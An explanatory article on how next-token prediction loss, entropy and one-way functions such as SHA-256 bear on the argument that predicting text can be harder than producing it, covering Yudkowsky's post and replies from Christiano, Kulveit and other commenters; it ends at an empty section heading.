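# When predicting text is harder than producing it: hashes, reversed text and other hard-to-invert sources

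## How language models are trained to predict text, and what makes a function hard to invert

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train these models on text produced by people and machines. Some of that text comes from processes that are easy to run forwards but very hard to run backwards, such as a program that scrambles a password into a string of digits. The claim that predicting a text can take more computation than writing it draws on machine learning, which studies how well models predict text, and on cryptography, which studies which computations are very hard to reverse.

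### Tokens, loss and training

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a common word, part of a rarer word, or a single character. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and at each step it outputs a probability for every token on the list. For the largest models, the training text, called the corpus, contains trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, books and computer code.

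Training needs a score, and the usual score is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the model gives the token "mat" a probability of 1/8. If "mat" comes next, the loss is 3 bits, because 1/8 is $2^{-3}$. At a probability of 1/2 it would have been 1 bit, at certainty zero, and at one in a million about 20 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. (Many papers take natural logarithms instead and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

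Training uses gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a text into probabilities. The training program takes a batch of text from the corpus, computes the loss at every token, and calculates for each parameter how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Together, these rates are the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch.

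The model's last operation converts a numerical score for each token into a probability. In the example, the training step pushes the score of "mat" up with a strength of 7/8, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The probability of "mat" might rise from 0.125 to 0.13, which would lower its loss from 3 bits to 2.94. The model can learn grammar or arithmetic without being told what they are, because it learns whatever lowers the loss, provided that a long series of small steps leads there.

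The amount of computation behind each prediction also matters. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers once for each token they predict. The model can reuse what it computed at earlier tokens, but every prediction uses the same number of layers, whether the next token is the last digit of a long multiplication or the "u" after a "q".

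A model can get around this limit by using a scratchpad, which is intermediate text it writes for itself before answering. Each token it writes gives it another pass, in which it can use the earlier results. Chatbots routinely do this when they answer hard questions. In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from the corpus, the model can't write a scratchpad. It must assign a probability to the corpus's next token in a single pass, and it sees intermediate steps only where the corpus contains them.

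### The chain rule and entropy

Next-token probabilities multiply up to the probability of a whole text. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, each in view of the tokens before it, the text as a whole has probability 1/64. Its loss is 6 bits, which is 3 + 2 + 1. In general, for a text $t_1, \ldots, t_m$,

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_m) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_m \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{m-1}).$$

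This is the chain rule. It is exact, and it explains why a program that only predicts the next token is also a model of complete texts.

In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) split the average loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the source (the person, program or mixture of both that produced the text). Entropy is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve, and a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities achieves it. The second part is the excess loss, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

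A source that prints 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, independently each time, has an entropy of 0.971 bits per digit. A model that assigns each digit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1 bit per digit, so its excess over the entropy is 0.029 bits per digit, or 29 bits over a thousand digits. We can calculate this excess because we know the source's probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English prose, so a developer can measure the total loss but can only estimate how much of it is excess.

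A model's loss on a text is also roughly the size of the file it could compress that text into. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns the model's probabilities into a code for the text that is at most 2 bits longer than the loss, a bound that Mazor and colleagues use. A model with a loss of 6,000 bits on a page could therefore compress that page to about 750 bytes.

The chain rule of probability works in any order. The probability of two things together is the probability of either one times the probability of the other given that one, so their total entropy is also the same in either order. For example, a month picked at random from the twelve has an entropy of $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits, and writing its season after it adds none, because the month determines the season. If the season comes first, it has 2 bits of entropy, and the month, now one of three, adds 1.58, which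 again makes 3.58 bits in total. The same holds for a text of any length read forwards, backwards or in some shuffled order. The order may change how the entropy is divided among the tokens, but not the total. This result concerns the true probabilities, not how much work it takes to compute them.

### Functions that are hard to invert

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Inverting it means finding an input that produces a given output. Some functions are about as easy to invert as to compute. For example, subtracting 7 undoes adding 7. But multiplying two primes appears to be easier than recovering them from their product, even when the primes are small. A person can multiply 1931 by 3571 on paper in a minute or two and get 6,895,601, but someone who has only the product and tries the primes in turn will need nearly three hundred divisions to find the factors.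 When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but the best published factoring methods for ordinary computers would take too long to be practical.

A one-way function is the idealised version of this. In the definition that Mazor and colleagues give, $f$ takes strings of $n$ bits to strings of $n$ bits, and an efficient algorithm computes it, "efficient" meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Now let $A$ be any efficient algorithm that tries to invert it. Draw an input $x$ at random, hand $f(x)$ to $A$, and see whether $A$ returns an input that works. The function is one-way if, for every such $A$,

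$$\Pr_x\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible: as $n$ grows, it eventually drops below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$.

The inverter doesn't have to find the original $x$, only some input that gives the same output. A function that maps every input to a string of zeros is therefore not one-way. Its output reveals nothing about $x$, but it is trivial to invert because any input works. The input $x$ must also be random, because a function that is hard to invert on a few inputs but easy on nearly all the rest is useless for cryptography.

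### Hashes, ciphers, encodings and pseudorandom generators

A hash function takes a text of almost any length, the plaintext, and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256 is among the most widely used. It belongs to a family that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised, and its digest is 256 bits long, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, at 4 bits each). The SHA-256 digest of "hello" is

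`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

and the digest of "Hello", with a capital, begins `185f8db3` and has no visible relation to it. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), it is "computationally infeasible" to find a message that corresponds to a given digest, or to find two messages with the same one.

SHA-256 has one fixed output length, so a definition about growing $n$ fits it only loosely. People call it one-way because it was designed to be hard to invert and they know of no useful shortcut. It protects only plaintexts that are hard to guess. Someone who suspects that a digest came from a common password can hash a list of a million common passwords and look for a match, which takes an ordinary computer seconds.

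A cipher uses a key to turn plaintext into ciphertext. Anyone who has the key can easily encrypt and decrypt messages, but recovering the plaintext without it should be hard. In the Vigenère cipher, each letter of the key determines how far to shift a letter of the message, so the key LEMON turns ATTACK into LXFOPV. Codebreakers learned to break this cipher in the nineteenth century, given enough ciphertext. Modern ciphers such as AES mix the key into the message over many rounds, and their designers aim to ensure that no attack works much better than trying the keys one by one.

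An encoding has no key, so anyone can decode it, though the result can look as unreadable as encrypted text. The most common encoding on the internet is base64, which programs use to send arbitrary data, such as images, through channels built for plain text. As *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies, an encoder takes three bytes (24 bits), splits them into four groups of 6 bits, and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64. The three letters of "foo" give the groups 25, 38, 61 and 47, which the table maps to "Zm9v". Decoding reverses these steps. Users have leaked passwords by mistaking base64 for encryption, so the standard warns that it gives no "computational confidentiality".

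A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. One common method is to hash a secret seed with 1 attached, then with 2 attached, and so on, where each digest adds 256 bits to the output. A million bits made this way from a 256-bit seed have at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of them, but they should pass any feasible test for randomness.

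The random-number functions in everyday programming languages usually fall short of this standard. A classic type multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Starting at 7, the rule "times 5, plus 3, remainder after division by 16" gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11. Anyone who knows the rule can continue the sequence from a single term, even though it looks haphazard.

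### How firm the assumption is

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. Mazor and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as widely conjectured, and note that a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. The P versus NP question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on what an answer could mean for encryption.

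A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would only show that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on randomly drawn inputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) therefore treats average-case, "cryptographic" assumptions as stronger than those of the P ≠ NP kind. The results on functions that no efficient learner can predict rely on these stronger assumptions.

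The assumption rests mainly on the failure of capable people, over decades, to invert the leading candidates, and new attacks could weaken that evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shared new results on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A newer family of encryption schemes relies on hard problems about lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices far faster, as the problems grow, than experts had thought possible. At the sizes now in use, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards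 for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, but says the field's projections urgently need to be re-evaluated.

None of this affects SHA-256, which is not based on lattices. But it does show that our belief that a particular function is one-way is based on the failure of people and machines, so far, to invert it. Theorems that begin "if one-way functions exist" are safer than that belief, because they require only that some one-way function exists.

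### Producing, predicting and judging

A lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 illustrates the difference between three easily confused tasks: producing a typical results page, judging whether a page looks genuine, and predicting an actual page. Any six different numbers in the range make a typical page. A page looks genuine if it has six numbers, all different and none above 49, so a made-up page will pass. Predicting Saturday's actual page is harder because there are 13,983,816 possible draws, and the best anyone can do is give each the same probability, at a loss of 23.7 bits. More computation would not help, because the predictor lacks information about the draw. With a digest or a large product, the obstacle may instead be a lack of computation.

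A pseudorandom generator is defined by what it produces, since its output must fool every efficient judge. Loss measures prediction, which is the only thing pretraining scores. A trained model can still be used to produce text if a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it. If the model had no excess loss, texts made this way would have the same distribution as those from the original source. However, just as the lottery machine produces perfect results without computing any probabilities, a program that prints convincing text need not contain any method for computing how likely a given next token was.

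## The argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it

People who learn that language models are trained on human writing often conclude that the models can't become smarter than the writers. They reason that a model only learns to imitate, and that imitating someone takes no ability the person lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known mainly for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, disputed this reasoning in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), posted in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post drew long comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. One commenter had heard the same argument from skilled Google engineers, who expected even huge networks to stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

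Yudkowsky answers that training scores the model on how well it predicts the text a particular person or machine wrote, which can be much harder than producing text a human could have written.

### Prime factors, hashes and a judge of realism

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. It is easy to write a line by picking two primes, multiplying them, and printing the product first. A model predicting the line sees only the product when it has to assign probabilities to the first prime. Nearly all the difficulty is in predicting that prime, because the model can then find the second by division.

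Part of the first prime can be easy to predict. If the list puts the smaller prime first and both have four digits, then a product of 6,895,601 means the smaller is at most 2,625, so its first digit is 1 or 2. Predicting the remaining digits requires factoring the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to do this for primes of any significant size, and uses the list only to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer did.

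A hash digest followed by its plaintext is a sharper example of the same point. Yudkowsky uses such pairs to contrast language models with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has a generator, which makes samples, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Suppose the discriminator has learned to compute hashes and rejects any pair that doesn't match. The generator can pass this test by choosing any phrase, hashing it, and putting the digest first. Producing a valid pair of its own would not lower a language model's training loss, which depends only on the pair in the corpus.

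This contrast depends on who picks the digest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected in the EA Forum thread that a GAN which has to complete a given text faces an even harder task than a next-token predictor. A generator given someone else's digest, for example, must find a plaintext that matches exactly, whereas a predictor lowers its loss even if it can only narrow the plaintext down to a few candidates.

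Yudkowsky's other examples involve people. Someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Giving "mongo" a probability of 20%, after hearing the first three words and reading the speaker's whole social media history, would be far harder than saying it, because the speaker could have said anything. Another example is an actress who can predict which errors a person will make and play them on stage. This ability doesn't make her as error-prone as that person.

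### The premises

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The corpus contains text such as digests followed by their plaintexts.
2. On this text, as on any other, a model's loss falls when it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.
3. Giving those tokens a high probability takes computation that the source of the text never performed.
4. Therefore a model could have every ability that its sources used in writing the corpus, and more ability would still lower its loss.

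The fourth step is the conclusion: the training objective isn't capped at the ability of the source.

The first premise is safe to accept, although Yudkowsky says only that such lists "probably" exist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave an example that is more likely to exist, web pages that explain RSA encryption. RSA keys contain the product of two large primes, and a page with a worked example may print the product before its factors. One such page is enough for the conclusion as stated, but the conclusion's practical importance depends on how common such text is.

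The difficulty of prediction also depends on the order in which a text presents things. A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on chess games between humans would learn to play human chess and would lose easily to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that this holds for text that follows events in the order they happened, but many texts give the outcome before the events that led to it. If every game record named the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a record that began by saying its own side had won. Titotal doubted this, because the model would still be matching patterns from human games. The doubt seems fair, since a line saying that White won makes good moves by White more likely but also makes blunders by Black more likely. Shlomi's more extreme case avoids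 this problem. In text that lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs, a predictor must find inputs that produce the listed outputs.

The second premise follows from the definition of the loss, but the loss gives no special weight to hard tokens. As another commenter pointed out, a model gains as much from predicting "capital" in "Nairobi, the capital of" as from predicting the country, if both predictions reduce the loss by the same number of bits.

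The third premise can fail in more ways. It assumes that functions like SHA-256 are hard to invert, which nobody has proved. It also fails for pairs of plaintext and digest that a model has seen before. The digest of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model can memorise it without inverting the function. One LessWrong commenter suggested that training would produce memorisation for anything particularly difficult. So the premise holds only for pairs the model hasn't seen, with plaintexts that are hard to guess.

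Yudkowsky claims that, in general, predicting a particular text takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. This claim is stronger than the examples support. The person who compiled the list of digests had an advantage because they knew each phrase before its digest existed. A program that recovers the phrases by hashing every candidate needs a great deal of computation but no insight. "In general" is also too strong, because prediction can take less work than production. A child who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time performs 99 additions, but a predictor who knows the formula gets 5,050 from one multiplication and one division.

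### What the source computed and what the predictor must compute

A concrete example makes the premises easier to assess. Suppose a program draws four words at random from a list of 1,024, hashes the phrase with SHA-256, and prints the phrase and the digest on one line. There are about 1.1 trillion equally likely phrases, so the phrase has 40 bits of entropy. The digest adds none, so the whole line has 40 bits whichever is printed first.

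If the program prints the digest first, a model that treats the digest as random characters has a loss of 256 bits on the digest and 40 bits on the phrase, 296 in total. A model that could invert the digest after seeing it would predict the phrase with no further loss, reducing the total to 256. To reach 40 bits, a model would also have to work out the 1.1 trillion possible digests in advance and spread its probability over only those. The program produced the line without doing either of these computations, by running the hash once, forwards.

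If the program prints the phrase first, an ideal predictor needs 40 bits for the phrase and none for the digest, which it can compute by running SHA-256 forward once. A machine, not a person, did that computation to produce the text, and it took a tiny fraction of a second. A model that learned to do it in a single pass would be doing something that people don't do in their heads but that its source could already do. A commenter in the LessWrong thread reported that GPT, when asked to hash a word, wrote nonsense of the right length in the right characters. The commenter thought this was more damning than failing to invert hashes. The training text includes descriptions of the hashing algorithm, while no general method of inverting it is known.

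Text that people composed slowly is a different case, because the author did do the work. Yudkowsky notes that a human can take an hour over a rap battle, while GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". Several commenters replied that rappers improvise, so an edited paragraph or a debugged program would have been a better example. The model has to be faster than the author, but it doesn't need any kind of ability that the author lacked. Comparing one pass with one hour also overstates the gap. The model gets 500 passes for a verse of 500 tokens, although it must assign probabilities to the opening line before it has seen the rest.

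Only the line that puts the digest before the phrase fully supports the third premise. When the phrase comes first, the premise is true of the human authors of the corpus but not of the machine that printed the digest. The premise is false for the rap battle, unless "computation" means computation at the speed of the battle.

An author can also write down something that nobody computed. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) restates the argument with an example credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors recording case histories of a new disease they don't understand see a cough and later a fever, and write down both. A model that has to predict the fever would do better with a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. Unlike the phrase behind a digest, though, the fever may not follow from the earlier text, and then no amount of computation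 would make it certain.

### Why a model can't choose the phrase first

A program can easily print convincing lines with the digest first, because it picks the phrase before it prints anything. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether a language model could learn to do the same internally.

One commenter described how a model could write flawless lines, each a digest followed by the phrase that produced it. The model would sample a set of phrases, compute their digests, discard the phrases that no longer fitted as it printed each character of the digest, and finally print the phrase that was left. But the commenter argued that training would push the model away from this method, even if it had a source of randomness. Training scores the model on the digest in the corpus, and the phrases it sampled almost certainly don't include the one that produced that digest. The model will instead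 learn to print a random-looking digest followed by an unrelated phrase.

A second commenter disagreed, arguing that raising the probability of the correct digest from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ would still lower the loss. The first replied that a policy with so low a success rate would do worse than one that gave every character its ordinary frequency.

Both can be right, depending on how much probability the model puts on its guesses. Suppose it hashes 1,000 of the 1.1 trillion phrases. The right one is among them about once in a billion lines. If the model puts half its probability on those 1,000 digests, it halves the probability of every other digest, which adds one bit to its loss on almost every line. If it puts only a billionth of its probability on them, its loss falls by an average of about 0.0000002 bits per line. That is a very small gain for computing a thousand hashes, and a model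 with finite capacity could almost certainly use the capacity better elsewhere.

The commenters agreed that the result depends on the plaintext being hard to guess. If the program drew from only 1,000 phrases, a predictor could hash them all once and save 246 of the 256 bits on every digest.

### Kulveit's objection

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit posted a long critical reply on both forums. Kulveit accepts that learning to predict internet text needn't stop at human intelligence, but rejects part of Yudkowsky's reasoning, mainly the statement that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the task of GPTs is harder than being an actual human.

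According to Kulveit, human brains also work to reduce the error in their predictions of what the senses will deliver. Without limits on resources, that task is as general and as hard as predicting the internet. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who helped analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the combined output of a vast number of collisions and the detectors that recorded them. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) draws the same parallel from predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this view, humans and GPTs differ in what they predict, how they are built and what limits they face, but not in any mathematical fact about the task.

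Kulveit gives most weight to the predictor's limits, because a bounded mind has to put its effort where it most reduces its prediction error. Only one of the "weird and incomprehensible Gods" would give "mongo" a 20% probability. A merely very smart predictor would see that a list of random words was coming and not try to work out which ones, especially if inferring the process behind them took a lot of computation. Similarly, the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, while trying to predict their random errors is like trying to predict the lottery.

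Kulveit therefore concludes that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what a loss function would reward. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because they want money, but the difficulty of the task reveals little about them. A later commenter on the same side offered the reader a million dollars for proving P ≠ NP within five minutes, then asked whether the offer had made the reader any smarter.

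Yudkowsky answered that the post had made only the narrower claim that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". The follow-up called even this comparison a "type error", because a task has no definite difficulty until someone sets a standard of performance. Predicting the next word almost perfectly is certainly harder than predicting one's own retina well enough to live as a typical human, but that comparison is uninformative. With realistic standards there is no clear ranking, since humans and GPT-4 each fail to do the other's task at the other's level.

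In a second answer, Yudkowsky said the post was simply a "Nope" to the inference that had prompted it, that a model trained to imitate humans needs no abilities humans lack. He agreed that the claim would be false if the comparison was between the tasks in the abstract, each solved perfectly.

The type-error objection seems right about the sentence it criticizes, which compares predicting text with being human. It doesn't apply to the numbered argument, which compares the computation that produced a particular text with the computation needed to predict that text to a stated loss. The four-word phrases show that this comparison makes sense. Kulveit's point about effort is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to base a forecast on the argument, because a model with limited capacity, trained mostly on ordinary prose, has many easier ways to lower its loss than attacking SHA-256.

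Commenters returned to the dispute in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One defended the post as a claim about which way the loss pushes a model, since better inference would still lower the loss for a model at roughly human ability. Another pointed out that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but that many people still get it wrong. Yudkowsky affirmed this as the intended reading. The hash example fits it awkwardly. It shows that the loss can fall further, but it is a poor example of the loss pushing a model to improve, because as far as anyone knows, a model that had worked out half of the inversion would do no better than one that had worked out none. Gradient descent needs small steps that each help a little. The list of primes offers a few, since a model can at least learn to get the first digit nearly right.

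### Perfect loss and the loss a model reaches

One of the reviewers accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The post's title says that trained models are predictors, but the post mainly argues that their training task is a prediction task. A system's training objective doesn't determine what it computes internally, so the title needs evidence from the models themselves.

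On the day the post appeared, Christiano had made a related distinction between a perfect loss on GPT-4's task and the loss GPT-4 actually reached. Christiano wrote that a perfect loss would obviously be much harder to achieve than being a human, so training on that loss could in principle produce wildly superhuman systems. But Christiano added that models can keep improving almost indefinitely and that GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit. Christiano thought reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than performing the human task at a human level.

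When another commenter asked why the difficulty of a task should matter only near the limit, Christiano gave the analogy of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. If a program trained on this game wins 33% of the time, it would be odd to praise it for performing well at a hard task, since guessing does just as well. In terms of loss, a model that gives each of the three moves the same probability has a loss of 1.58 bits, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Training therefore has 1.58 bits of loss to remove, and the program has removed none of it.

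A sceptic in the LessWrong thread saw no point in discussing perfect prediction, because nobody had made a plausible case that real architectures could come close to it. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting the claim that imitation made superhuman ability impossible, and that he could do so without forecasting how close real architectures would come.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss function doesn't determine the answer. One could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, then part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans wrote down, which work for the model for the same reasons they worked for people.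 Christiano thought each method was better in some respects, because models also pick up a great deal of unstated knowledge about news stories that people lack. The copied steps would hardly matter for a model with a nearly perfect loss, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models got that close, so the balance between the two is an empirical question.

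## Missing information and missing computation

A predictor can fail to predict the next token because it lacks information, as with Saturday's lottery numbers, or because it lacks computation, as with a phrase printed after its hash. Both add bits to the loss, and much real text involves a mixture of the two.

### Measuring the two barriers

Let $X$ be the text so far and $Y$ the token that comes next. The height of the informational barrier is the conditional entropy

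$$H(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)\right],$$

where $P$ is the source's true probability and the average runs over the texts that the source produces. No predictor can have a lower average loss. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, conditional entropy is a property of the data and not of the model. It never rises when the predictor sees more of the preceding text, and it often falls.

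The computational barrier depends on who is predicting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone could use, such as every transformer of a certain size or every program that finishes within a million steps. The lowest average loss that this set allows is its V-entropy:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

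Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to $Y$ after seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-entropy equals ordinary entropy. With a smaller set it can only be higher, and the difference is the height of the computational barrier. A trained model may also fall short of the best predictor in its set, because gradient descent didn't find it. So a model's average loss $L$ has three parts:

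$$L = \underbrace{H}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{(H_{\mathcal{V}} - H)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{(L - H_{\mathcal{V}})}_{\text{training}}.$$

The excess loss is the sum of the last two.

Xu and colleagues also define V-information, the number of bits that seeing $X$ saves a limited predictor on $Y$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Without a limit on computation, this is Shannon's mutual information, which is the same in both directions and which no processing of $X$ can increase. With a limit, it can differ between the two directions, and processing $X$ can increase it. Suppose an army intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's terms, the messages already contain information about the opponent's plans, and decrypting them adds nothing. But decryption creates usable information for an analyst who can read English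 but can't break ciphers, because the analyst learns almost nothing from the encrypted messages and a lot from the decrypted ones.

V-entropy gives an odd answer for single facts. Few people could tell you the trillionth digit of pi, but one of the ten predictors "always 0", "always 1" and so on has a loss of zero on it, and any reasonable set contains all ten. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a definition that also counts the length of the predictor. Among all programs $\mathrm{P}$ that run within $T$ steps, they take the one that minimises

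$$|\mathrm{P}| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|\mathrm{P}|$ is the program's length in bits and $X$ is now a whole dataset. The second term, for that program, is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$. (The program's length is their "epiplexity", a measure of the structure in the data.) A program can still have a million far digits of pi built in, but the list would add about as many bits to its length as it removed from its loss.

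Pseudorandom data has much higher time-bounded entropy than ordinary entropy. If a generator stretches a $k$-bit seed to $n$ bits, the output has at most $k$ bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is more than $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$ for any time limit $T$ that grows as a fixed power of the length, so nearly every bit is unpredictable to a predictor with such a limit. Here $\varepsilon$ is the generator's negligible risk of detection.

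Cryptographers have an older measure, pseudoentropy, that uses tests instead of predictors. Roughly, a source has $k$ bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish its output from that of some source with $k$ bits of true entropy.

### The hash example in full

The program from the earlier example prints a random four-word phrase, which has 40 bits of entropy, and the phrase's 256-bit digest. The table gives the expected loss on a whole line, to the nearest bit, for predictors that know the word list and the format but differ in how many hashes they can compute before each token.

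| Hashes per token | Phrase first | Digest first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 296 |
| 1 | 40 | 296 |
| $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) | 40 | 286 |
| $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 40 | 276 |
| $2^{30}$ (about a billion) | 40 | 266 |
| $2^{40}$ (every phrase) | 40 | 40 |

A predictor limited to one hash saves 256 bits when predicting the digest from the phrase, but almost nothing when predicting the phrase from the digest. These savings are the V-information in each direction for that predictor, whereas the mutual information is 40 bits in either direction.

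Larger budgets help with the end of the phrase. A predictor that has seen the digest and the first three words can try each of the 1,024 possible fourth words and keep the one whose hash matches. That takes $2^{10}$ hashes and saves 10 bits. With $2^{20}$ hashes it can find the last two words together. In general, a budget of $2^b$ hashes recovers about the last $b$ bits of the plaintext, so each further bit doubles the work. (Because the tokens here are whole words, most of the saving comes in steps of 10 bits.)

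The last row doesn't follow this pattern. A predictor that can hash all 1.1 trillion phrases can also predict the digest. Each character of the digest rules out about fifteen sixteenths of the remaining phrases, so after ten or twelve characters usually only one is left. The predictor then knows the other fifty-odd characters and the whole phrase, so its entire loss of 40 bits comes from the start of the digest. Computing the first billion hashes saves only 30 bits, and increasing the number to 1.1 trillion saves another 226.

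Finzi and colleagues trained language models on a small problem of this kind. They started with 32 random bits and applied four steps of "rule 30", a cellular automaton in which each bit's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. They then hid the first $h$ starting bits and trained a model to predict the result from the remaining ones. The loss fell to $h$ bits, the limit set by the hidden information, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with $h$. This is what we'd expect if the model ran all $2^h$ possible starts through the rule and eliminated those that didn't fit the output so far, a search that the program generating the data doesn't do. The growth in computation doesn't prove that the model searched this way, though, and four steps of rule 30 on 32 bits are much simpler than SHA-256.

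Levin's measure Kt puts missing bits and computing time on one scale. For a given output, it is the minimum, over all programs that produce that output, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a version of Kt to grade hard-to-solve, easy-to-check questions for AI systems. If one hash takes about 4,000 steps, or $2^{12}$, then finding a four-word phrase from its digest comes to roughly 52 bits, 40 for the choice of phrase and 12 for checking each candidate. Doubling the total search time adds one bit.

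### Lookup tables and salts

A predictor can also compute the hashes in advance and store them, so that it only has to look up each digest. The digests of a million common passwords take up 32 megabytes. Those of all the four-word phrases would take up 35 terabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for the parameters of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes each. In practice, a language model's stored digests are also limited to those it saw in training.

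To share annotations of copyrighted novels without sharing the novels, Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, hash every word separately. As they point out, if they used full SHA-256 digests, anyone could recover the text by hashing the whole vocabulary of the language and looking up each digest in the resulting table. They therefore shorten each digest so that several words share it, and even a complete table only narrows a digest down to a set of words. This replaces a computational barrier with an informational one, although a good language model could often use the surrounding words to choose the right word from the set, which would make the text easier to recover than it seems.

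Password systems usually use a salt instead, which is a random string that the system adds to each password before hashing and stores beside the digest. A precomputed table would have to cover every combination of password and salt, which is infeasible with a 128-bit salt. But someone who sees the salt can still hash a million common passwords with it, so a weak password is about as easy to find by trial as it would be without a salt.

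If the text leaves out the salt, the salt's length determines whether the predictor lacks information or only computation. Suppose the password is one of a million (about 20 bits) and the salt has 128 bits. There are about $2^{148}$ combinations of password and salt and $2^{256}$ possible digests, so almost certainly only one combination fits the digest. A predictor with unlimited computation would find it, but no one could do that much computation in practice. With a hidden salt of 512 bits, every password would fit the digest with about $2^{256}$ different salts, so the digest would reveal practically nothing about the password, and no amount of computation would help.

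### Dice, pi, invented words and the news

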